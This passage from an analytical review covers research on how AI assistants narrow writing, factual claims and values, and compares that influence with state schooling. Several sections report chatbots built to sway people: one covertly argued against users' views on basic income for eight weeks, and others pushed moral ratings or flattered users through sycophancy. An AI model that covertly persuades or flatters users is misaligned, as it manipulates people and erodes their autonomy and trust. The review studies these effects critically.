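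Outside the laboratory, college admissions essays also seem to have become more alike. The neuroscientist Adam Green compared essays from before and after language models came into wide use around 2022, and found that "suddenly everyone's life got a lot more similar", according to Design Observer (2026). Applicants had probably begun to choose the same kinds of experience to write about, or to describe different experiences in the same way, since their lives had presumably not changed that quickly.

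It is unclear whether less variety would slow innovation. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that it would, because each generation would have fewer variations to build on. In *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ghafouri agrees that AI makes ideas within a field more alike, but thinks this could make them easier to combine with ideas from other fields. He expects this benefit only if people question and rework what an AI gives them, which few participants in the co-writing experiments seem to have done.

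A shared assistant affects some cultures more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about topics connected with their culture, some with an assistant's suggestions and others without. The suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western styles and also affected what they wrote about. The Americans gained more efficiency from the suggestions than the Indians did.

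The formula shows why this could happen even if the assistant pulled everyone's writing a tenth of the way toward a common point. If that point is close to how Americans already write, a tenth of the way is a bigger change for an Indian than for an American. The variation between the two groups then shrinks mostly because Indians have changed how they write.

### Factual claims

People also use AI assistants to look things up. To find out how varied the answers are, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 language models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then calculated:

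diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The result is an effective number of different claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, its diversity is about 2.6.

Every model was less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, against 3,110 for the search results, which makes it about 16% less diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, but 18.7% is how much more diverse the search results were than GPT-5.

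Wright and colleagues consider search a weak baseline because they used only 40 pages per topic and a single search term. But the comparison also favours search in one way: they counted all 40 pages, while many people read only the first one or two, which are often the same for everyone. People may therefore take a much narrower range of facts from a search engine than the study suggests. Some of the extra claims on the web may also be wrong, and losing those would be an improvement.

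Over three years, the models' answers had become more diverse in every family except Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so results from GPT-3.5 may not apply to current assistants. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more. Looking up web pages before answering raised average diversity from about 940 to about 1,600.

The gains from looking things up were larger for topics about the United States than for those about many other countries. Wright and colleagues also compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the answers reflected the English articles on local people and events significantly more than the articles in the country's own language, and for no country was the reverse true. Someone who asks in English about an event in another country will therefore tend to get the version English speakers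 wrote.

### When models learn from text they helped write

Companies train new models partly on internet text, some of which people wrote with older models. Morteza Dehghani, a psychologist who worked on the study of 880,000 texts, told USC Dornsife that "the cycle reinforces itself". This is plausible, but whether the cycle steadily reduces variety depends on what else influences writers.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of the cycle. In simplified form, each writer's style changes at every step as follows:

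next style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × AI's style]

The number α measures how quickly the writer adapts, and λ measures how strongly the writer conforms to the AI. If the AI never changes, each writer settles at the mixture in the square brackets. Differences between writers then shrink to (1 − λ) times the differences between their preferred styles, so λ plays the same role as a in the earlier formula.

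If the company keeps retraining the AI on what these writers produce, and they all conform to it equally, the final spread of their styles is exactly the same as it would be without retraining. Retraining changes only the style they converge on.

For example, one writer prefers 10-word sentences, another prefers 30-word ones, and λ is 0.1. If the AI always favours 26 words, the writers end up at 11.6 and 29.6. If the company retrains the AI on their writing, its preference drifts to their average of 20, and they end up at 11 and 29. The gap between them is 18 words in both cases. When writers conform to different degrees, retraining can also change the spread, and in the paper's simulations it reduced diversity somewhat further.

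Personalized assistants preserve more variety than a shared one because each learns partly from its own user. If λ is 0.5, a shared AI leaves half of the original differences between writers, while an AI that gets two-thirds of its feedback from its own user and one-third from everyone leaves three-quarters. However, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Culture*, Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues (2024) studied how humans and AI shape each other's beliefs and found that less globalized AI can protect diversity at first but risks eliminating it later.

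Thejaswi and colleagues also model why people would conform. A writer in their model gains from sounding clear and polished, loses by abandoning a preferred style, and values standing out from others. Each writer who conforms leaves the others with less to stand out from, but has no reason to take that loss into account. Suppose the gain from sounding like the AI is 3, the loss from giving up one's own style is 1, and the value of standing out is 1. Each writer then moves two-thirds of the way towards the AI, although moving halfway would be best for the group. The variance in their writing is less than half of what it would be if everyone moved halfway. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured such gains and losses in real writers.

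### What lock-in would require

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from style to beliefs. It proposes that models learn what people believe, repeat it to them and then learn from what people write next. If this cycle repeats often enough, it could entrench existing beliefs and values, including false beliefs, and reduce their diversity.

Such a cycle would cause a permanent loss of diversity only if several conditions held. People would have to keep moving towards what the AI tells them. Most of them would have to use the same model, or models that give much the same answers. New models would have to learn mainly from text that AI had already influenced, with too little independent writing to offset it. Influences outside the cycle, such as personal experience or an argument with a friend, would have to be too weak to make people's ideas diverge again.

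The creativity tests support the assumption that different models give similar answers. The evidence on training is less worrying so far. Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims in most model families, whereas we would expect less variety if AI-influenced text were already narrowing what models learn. They warn that looking up web pages might stop helping if AI-generated pages come to dominate the web.

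Thejaswi and colleagues' most important assumption is that each writer has a preferred style that never changes, which keeps writers from becoming identical unless they conform completely. If writers instead came to prefer whatever they wrote last, each round with λ = 0.1 would remove a tenth of the remaining differences. After ten rounds, the standard deviation would be 35% of its original size and the variance 12%, and nothing would bring the old differences back.

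In their panel studies, Kiley and Vaisey compared much the same two possibilities for attitudes and found that most adults return to a settled baseline. If styles and values behave like attitudes, adults who formed their preferences before 2022 should be fairly well protected from lock-in. Children who learn to write with an assistant may not be, because the assistant could help shape the baseline they later return to.

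### Whether uniform language means uniform values

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of the evidence, argues that more uniform language will narrow people's perspectives, including their values. Models learn from text that over-represents wealthy, English-speaking societies, so their answers favour the outlook of those societies. The ideas that occur to people depend partly on the cues around them, and an assistant gives millions of people the same cues. Even people who never use an assistant may adjust their language to match messages others wrote with one.

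The evidence is strongest for the early steps of this argument. Models' answers vary less than people's in several respects, and people who use models produce somewhat more uniform work. Slanted suggestions can also shift attitudes, at least for a few minutes. But Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite no study in which a population's values became more alike because people used AI.

Their claim also assumes that language and values change together, which the history of schooling in France and Tornedalen gives reason to doubt.

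The study of 880,000 texts includes some direct but mixed evidence on how writing expresses values. Among 3,641 texts, people who cared more about loyalty used slightly more words about friends. After AI rewrote the texts, this link was no longer statistically significant, and Sourati and colleagues count it among those that AI "washed away", although the correlation fell only from 0.075 to 0.060. The link between caring about purity and using religious words was stronger and stayed at about 0.21. These tests show how well readers could detect an author's values after rewriting, but they cannot show that the author's values changed.

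People may also resist uniformity because they want to be different. *Dialects for Humans Sounding Distinct from LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that dialects form partly because people want to show which group they belong to. It predicts that humans will develop ways of writing that set them apart from AI.

Some writers avoid words that people associate with AI. A study by Juzek and the philosopher Zina Ward found that the use of "delves" in scientific abstracts rose by more than 6,000% between 2020 and 2024. Ward now removes the word from her own writing. "It has this stigma now," she told the Star Tribune. Richard Fisher, an editor at the magazine Aeon, encourages his writers to be more conversational and "more human".

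If enough people avoided writing like AI assistants, they could offset much of the assistants' effect on style. If half of all writers moved a tenth of the way towards the average style and the other half moved away from it by the same proportion, the variance would rise by 1%. But writers who all avoid the same words and punctuation may create another common style.

People can also avoid only what they recognize. The linguist Emily Bender tries not to read AI-generated text, but she told Axios that people often send it to her and "I won't know". Writers can easily delete "delve", but that doesn't remove an example or argument that the assistant also gave to thousands of other people. Values would be even harder to protect this way, because no particular words reveal a preference for security over independence.

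## Conversations with chatbots and their effects on values, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot can ask people why they hold a view and respond to their reasons, whereas a writing assistant offers suggestions that the writer can ignore. Many experiments have measured how far conversations with chatbots move opinions about politics and policy, but very few have measured their effect on values.

### Persuasion about beliefs and policy

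In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind. Conversations with chatbots also shift political opinions, and part of the shift lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked British adults to discuss political statements with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

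In these experiments, researchers choose a subject and pay people to talk about it. Velez and colleagues instead let people talk about whatever they liked. They built their own chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

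The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Another randomly chosen group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations. In a referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have changed about 1 vote in 100, compared with 21 in 100 for the open conversation.

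The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose last opening for a covert argument came within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week. These people were not randomly selected, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades within days.

The covert arguments were also rare. Four in ten participants never received one, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Other subjects would have offered still fewer openings. Abortion, for example, came up in only 0.04% of conversations. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, and their views moved no further. A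 typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and passing remarks may be too weak to persuade. They were still noticeable enough that participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a favourable account and the rest a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So effects on attitudes can last for weeks, at a reduced size, if people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

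### A thinking partner that took no side

Unlike these, the experiment by Rahman and colleagues measured values directly and used chatbots that were not supposed to persuade anyone. Their instructions were to act as a "thinking partner" who helps the user reason, without recommending an action, arguing for a value or settling the question. The instructions named no values.

Each of the 200 participants wrote advice to three people who had posted on Reddit about a dilemma between their own interests and their obligations to others. One was the person with the job offer in another city. Another was an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. The third was a 23-year-old who paid half the rent at home and did most of the caring for a disabled sibling, but had signed a lease two hours away. The order of the dilemmas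 varied between participants.

Participants wrote the first and last pieces of advice without help. Before writing the second, 150 of them discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 with each. The other 50 read a text of about 350 words in the same chat window. The researchers had made this text by combining the three models' summaries of the considerations already in the post. Both groups therefore saw AI-written text about the dilemma, but only the 150 who used a chatbot could reply to it.

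After each piece of advice, participants rated how much they resembled nineteen of Schwartz's one-sentence portraits, from 1 to 6, with different portraits each time. The main score was:

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

O, E, C and T are a person's average ratings for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, and the multipliers are the number of portraits in each group. The score omits two values that each overlap two groups. Someone who averages 4.2 on the personal portraits and 4.6 on the social ones scores −0.4, which is roughly where participants began.

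| Chatbot | Shift towards personal focus, compared with readers of the fixed text | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

The differences between the chatbots could easily be due to chance. With all three, most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values that contains achievement and power. Participants mainly described themselves as more ambitious than before, and did not report caring much less about other people.

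Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots passed on the Western leaning that earlier studies found in commercial models. This is possible, but the experiment could not test it because it did not vary the models' values. A simpler explanation may be that anyone who spends longer talking through somebody's career or escape from home starts to think about their own ambitions. People who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the task than people who read, and they had to send several messages. A group that discussed the dilemma with another person would have helped to separate the two explanations.

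By the end of the next task, within the same half-hour session, the difference between people who had chatted and people who had read was close to zero, somewhere between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About a third of this narrowing came from the readers, who drifted towards personal focus as the session went on, so the people who had chatted had not gone all the way back to where they started.

The shift was shared across participants, but neither what they valued most nor what they wrote became detectably more alike. Participants reused words and ideas from their own chatbot's messages, and their advice resembled those messages more than it resembled what the same model had told someone else about the same dilemma. But each conversation followed its user's questions, and chatbot users' advice was no more alike than that of people who had read the fixed text.

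By the last task, people who had chatted did differ less in how sharply they ranked their values. For example, two people may both put kindness above power, one by three points and the other by half a point. Relative to the readers, the contraction was 39% of the original spread. This is hard to interpret because it appeared only after the shift in the average had gone, and it partly reflects a growing spread among the readers. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest convergence in the values themselves.

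Participants liked all three chatbots, and how much they liked theirs did not predict how far their own values shifted.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a much longer-lasting effect. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, and rate each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot based on ByteDance's Doubao model. The chatbot tried to change the rating in four of the conversations and chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs, in the other four. Participants rated each scenario again after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenarios a third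 time about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Harmless conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The abstract says the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings after the conversation did not differ significantly from those two weeks later.

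A bigger problem is regression to the mean. Suppose someone usually thinks the manager deserves a 7 but is in a severe mood and answers 8. Their next answer will probably be closer to 7, whether or not anyone argues with them. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so regression to the mean would look just like persuasion. The table's row for the harmless conversations does not rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings, and falls in one would cancel rises in the other.

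The study's main index of persuasion has the same weakness. The index counts a drop in rating from 8 to 7 as +0.125 after a persuasive conversation but as −0.125 after a harmless one. Regression in high ratings therefore raises the score for the persuasive chatbot and lowers it for the harmless one.

Teng and colleagues address the objection in a supplement. They divided the scenarios with harmless conversations into those that people had first rated above 5 and those rated below it, then compared each group with the scenarios the chatbot had argued about that started on the same side of 5. Immediately after the conversation, only ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had argued about had changed. This answers the objection well for the immediate effect, though the evidence is stronger for strictness (p = 0.008) than for leniency (p = 0.045). There was also probably little regression, because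 people were unlikely to forget their first answers within five minutes.

The reply fails for the third rating because two weeks is long enough for people to forget their earlier ratings. High ratings that no chatbot had argued about fell significantly between the second rating and the third, as regression to the mean would predict, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. The two sets of ratings were therefore moving closer together, though Teng and colleagues take the result as proof that the persuasion lasted. If both sets began at 7.5, for example, the chatbot might lower one to 7.0 at once, and regression might lower the other to 7.1 by the second week, shrinking the gap from 0.5 to 0.1. To show that the persuasion lasted, they would need to compare the change from the first rating to the last in the two matched sets, which they do not report. They could have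 avoided the problem by choosing the direction of the chatbot's arguments at random.

Some of the effect may have lasted, but the evidence from Hong Kong is too weak to show how much. In the larger experiments on political opinion, roughly a third to three-fifths of an effect survived for several weeks, and moral judgements may behave similarly.

Despite its title, the study also measured attitudes more than values, because each rating concerned a single act. Participants rated how much punishment each person deserved as well, and the chatbot had no detectable effect on the overall punishment measure after two weeks. If participants had come to care less about fairness in general, their views on punishment would probably have changed too.

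### Why one effect could fade and the other last

Both results could be right, even though one effect disappeared within half an hour and the other apparently lasted at least two weeks. In Hong Kong, people faced the same eight scenarios each time, so someone who had heard that the manager may have been under pressure from the family could remember that argument two weeks later and apply it to the same manager. The Americans described themselves in general terms after a new dilemma about a different family, and the thinking partner had given them no conclusion to remember.

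If this reading is right, a conversation can change a person's judgment of a case for weeks, while their value priorities return to normal almost at once. Neither team tested the effect of a chatbot arguing openly for a value, such as ambition or obedience.

### Distrust of an assistant that favours the other party

People may resist a chatbot if they think it favors the other political side. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to talk each person out of one of these beliefs in three exchanges.

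Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read nothing, a quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, and half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group read a stronger version of the message, with a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, beside Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike.

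Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people saw no warning. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they saw the strongest partisan warning, and by 23% less when they saw the milder one. Among people who had strongly held the belief, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

The transcripts give some idea of why. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest or brushing the chatbot off. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. They resisted, but on average they still moved towards the economists' view, so this was not a backlash.

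The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28%. Everyone in the experiment was chosen because they held a mistaken belief, and everyone had a persuasive conversation, so some of the 1.20 points may be regression to the mean, which no warning can prevent. If regression accounted for 0.2 points, the warning would have removed a third of the real persuasion.

A warning about chatbots can reduce their influence without mentioning political parties. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots' answers may emphasize one side. The warning reduced opinion change on housing and other political questions by about half. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.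 Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The general warning worked so well here that the result is slightly puzzling, because DiGiuseppe and Robison found their general warning less effective than the partisan ones. The difference may be in the wording. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message described bias as a flaw that companies try to correct, whereas Orchinik and Rand's raised the possibility of a motive. People probably resist someone who wants to change their mind more than someone who makes honest mistakes.

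Both results contrast with the co-writing experiments, in which warnings did not reliably help. Users can dispute a persuasive chatbot's claims in their replies, and the transcripts show that suspicious users did. A writing assistant only continues the user's text, so there is no exchange in which to object. This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiments also differed in their topics and warnings, and nobody has compared the two kinds of assistant in a single trial.

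None of these experiments checked whether the warnings still worked days later. Repeated partisan attacks on AI companies might have more effect than one paragraph in a survey, or people might get used to them. Among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that such beliefs could affect which assistant people choose. If each party's supporters chose different assistants, the assistants might push the two groups apart rather than move everyone in one direction.

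### Sycophancy

The same thing could happen with a single assistant that agrees with everybody. Two sisters might inherit some money, one inclined to save it and the other to spend it, and ask the same chatbot for advice. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with or flatter their users, would lead the chatbot to give the saver reasons to save and the spender reasons to spend. The average of their choices might stay the same while the gap between them grew, which is the opposite of homogenization. Over time, assistants would entrench people's existing differences in values.

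Some evidence supports this fear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave people replies that either took their side in a conflict or did not. Those who received agreement were more convinced that they were in the right. The effect appeared both in hypothetical conflicts, where most outside judges thought the user was wrong, and in conversations about conflicts from people's own lives. However, the study does not show whether people became more self-righteous than they would have been without any chatbot, because it only compared a chatbot that agreed with one that didn't.

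Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included that missing comparison. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, or whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

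The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because people who decided alone had also stated a leaning. Of 249 researchers asked for a prediction, 82% expected the chatbot to push the two sides further apart. Even the chatbot with the extra instructions brought them closer together, though less than the ordinary one did.

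The most likely reason is that a flattering answer can still contain information. The ordinary chatbot mentioned facts and some opposing arguments, and it made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also think users expect flattery and allow for it. People who used AI every week converged more than people who rarely did, which fits this idea.

Convergence was about as strong on moral questions as on others, so the result does not depend on arithmetic problems where the chatbot had the right answer. But giving a stranger a dollar is very different from deciding whether to forgive a brother. Someone in a family quarrel badly wants to be right, and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Both experiments' results may therefore be correct for the situations they studied. Neither experiment measured values or followed people through months of agreement.

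Users in this experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so their preferences gave a company no reason to make its assistant more flattering. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, they found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

### Personalization and repeated use

An assistant that remembers its users could entrench differences between them more effectively than one that only agrees with them, because it could fit its arguments to each user's religion, politics or past complaints. So far, experiments on people have found a smaller effect than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to a person's background or initial opinion made only a small difference to how persuasive a chatbot was, and that changing the model, its training or its rhetorical strategy mattered more.

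In a longer study, *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their opinion of its usefulness and competence changed over the week, mostly because of repeated use rather than the version they had. Personalization did affect how people shared information and sought advice. The study shows how a habit of confiding in an assistant might begin, but because it did not measure values, it does not show how that habit affects a person's priorities.

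Simulations suggest that personalization plays a larger role. For *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, such as that parents should be free to modify their unborn children's genes. Language models played participants with given ages, politics and religions, who exchanged views with each other and with an AI adviser over several rounds. The researchers then measured how far the adviser had changed the group's average rating on a five-point scale.

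In mixed groups, an adviser that argued against each person changed the average by 0.12 points if it knew nothing about them and by 0.21 if it had their profile. Profiles made no significant difference when the adviser was neutral. A neutral adviser had more influence in groups of like-minded people than in mixed groups (0.12 points compared with 0.07), apparently because it interrupted the way like-minded people reinforce each other.

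Grisold and Schneider acknowledge that these are only hypotheses about people. A language model with "religious, aged 62" in its instructions may respond to an argument about religion far more predictably than a religious woman of 62 would. The experiments on real people deserve more weight, and they found that personalization mattered less.

An experiment with people provides better evidence that the effects of repeated contact with a biased system can add up. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants sets of twelve faces, exactly half of which were more sad than happy on average, and asked them to classify each set as more sad or more happy. After answering, participants saw the answer of an AI that was biased towards "sad". They had called 49.9% of the sets sad before being exposed to the AI.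 By the last round they called 61.4% sad, although they still gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Judging faces in half a second is very different from weighing ambition against loyalty. The participants also saw the AI's verdict 300 times. In the basic-income experiment, Velez and colleagues surveyed people every week and found no sign that the covert arguments had a cumulative effect, but participants averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income over the eight weeks.

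## Which mechanisms of schooling AI assistants share in 2026

The chatbot experiments lasted between half an hour and a few months, whereas French and Chinese schools taught each child for years. No study has followed people through years of using AI assistants, so the best available substitute is to ask which of the features that made schools effective also apply to assistants.

### Compulsion

No country makes people use an AI assistant the way France made children attend school after 1882, and governments disagree about whether children should use one at all. Estonia's AI Leap programme set out in 2025 to give 20,000 upper-secondary pupils a chatbot for their studies. In December 2025 El Salvador announced a larger plan with xAI to bring the company's chatbot, Grok, into more than 5,000 public schools over two years. A pupil whose teacher sets work on a chatbot can't easily avoid it. But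 having to use a chatbot is very different from having to reproduce its opinions in an exam, as Chinese pupils had to do with their politics textbooks.

By contrast, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of AI in September 2026. New York City began a one-year moratorium on AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers around 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the district's pupils, according to Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. Los Angeles removed generative AI from the devices it issues to pupils of every age. Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026) reports that some districts in five other states also have bans and that Chicago could follow. Some high-school students in New York will have to take lessons about AI, according to The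 EDU Ledger's *Why Schools Are Rolling Back AI Access*. That requirement does not make them learn from AI assistants.

*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) traces both bans to parents' concerns about technology in schools. Unlike the German parents in Ohio, who had to work around the school, these parents got the school to keep a technology out. However, they seem to have worried mainly about how much children learn, not what they come to value.

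The bans may not change much. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and reversed the decision within months, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. Klein says a ban is very difficult to enforce now that so many digital tools have AI built in. Schools also have little control over what pupils do at home. If the bans were effective, a rule that stops at eighth grade in one city would give researchers a comparison group.

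### The formative years

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) shows that this rule achieves little. In a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion. Nearly half of teenagers and a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used AI at least weekly in their free time. If the formative-years hypothesis is right, assistants are reaching people at the age when their values form.

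AI assistants also reach adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 54% of American adults under 30 said they used chatbots to search for information, as did 53% of those aged 30 to 49, 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of those 65 and older. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and that the share of messages from people over 35 is rising in nearly every country. OpenAI has since put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

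A school reform takes about sixty years to reach the whole adult population. Chatbots reached half of Americans under 50 in a little over three years. Most of these people are past school age, so wide reach does not by itself imply a large effect.

### Hours of exposure

Both teenagers and younger children in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey spent about an hour with AI on days when they used it. At that rate, a teenager who uses a chatbot twice a week spends about 100 hours a year with it, and one who uses it every day spends about 365. A school year of 180 six-hour days is 1,080 hours. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that more than one in four American teenagers in a Pew survey from autumn 2025 used chatbots every day.

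Most of this time has little to do with values. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move across the world. Health accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

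A 2025 study of ChatGPT found a lower share, classifying 1.9% of messages as about relationships or personal reflection, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Its categories are narrower, since they leave out careers and health, and it measured a share of messages rather than conversations. Even so, 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is nearly 48 million.

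Each person spends little time getting personal guidance from an AI assistant. A teenager who used a chatbot for an hour every day, with 6% of that time on personal guidance, would get about 22 hours of it a year. In East German schools, nearly 14% of lessons in grades 7 to 10 were in subjects devoted to socialism, which would be about 150 hours in a 1,080-hour school year. The comparison is rough, because Claude's users are not typical teenagers and a conversation about a job may be longer or shorter than one about homework, but only a large error would close a sevenfold gap.

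The 6% leaves out other ways assistants could influence people. Someone who asks for help with an essay on the death penalty is not asking for personal guidance, but the co-writing experiments suggest that the help could affect their opinion. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 54% of American teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, compared with 12% who had used them for emotional support or advice. According to CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

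Adults bring serious matters to assistants too. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a Stanford study of Claude conversations from April and May 2026, which found that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. A manager drafting a dismissal letter has to weigh fairness against the firm's interests, even if the request mentions neither.

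### What assistants favour

A national textbook gives every pupil the same text, but assistants write a new answer each time, so they could teach everybody the same thing only if their answers leaned in the same direction. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Growth First, Care Second*, using 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, one for men, one for women, one on careers and one on friendship.

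Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option, here fulfilment and stability. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%. The team then sorted 2,288 different values into four groups that closely match Schwartz's: exploration and growth (openness to change), achievement and impact (self-enhancement), security and stability (conservation), and benevolence and connection (self-transcendence).

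They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose an option in every dilemma, and scored each group of values as follows:

Rᵢ = (Rᵢⱼ + Rᵢₖ + Rᵢₗ)/3

Here Rᵢⱼ is the share of dilemmas between group i and group j in which the model chose the option based on i. If the model chose growth over security in 60% of their dilemmas, over achievement in 50% and over benevolence in 70%, growth's score would be 60%. A score of 50% means the model chose a group's option as often as it chose the alternative.

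Benevolence and connection had the lowest score with all three models. Growth scored significantly higher than security, but growth and achievement did not differ significantly. Growth and achievement both have a personal focus in Schwartz's scheme, so the models leaned the same way as the people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did after talking to a chatbot. Context mattered somewhat, as security won more often and growth less often in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

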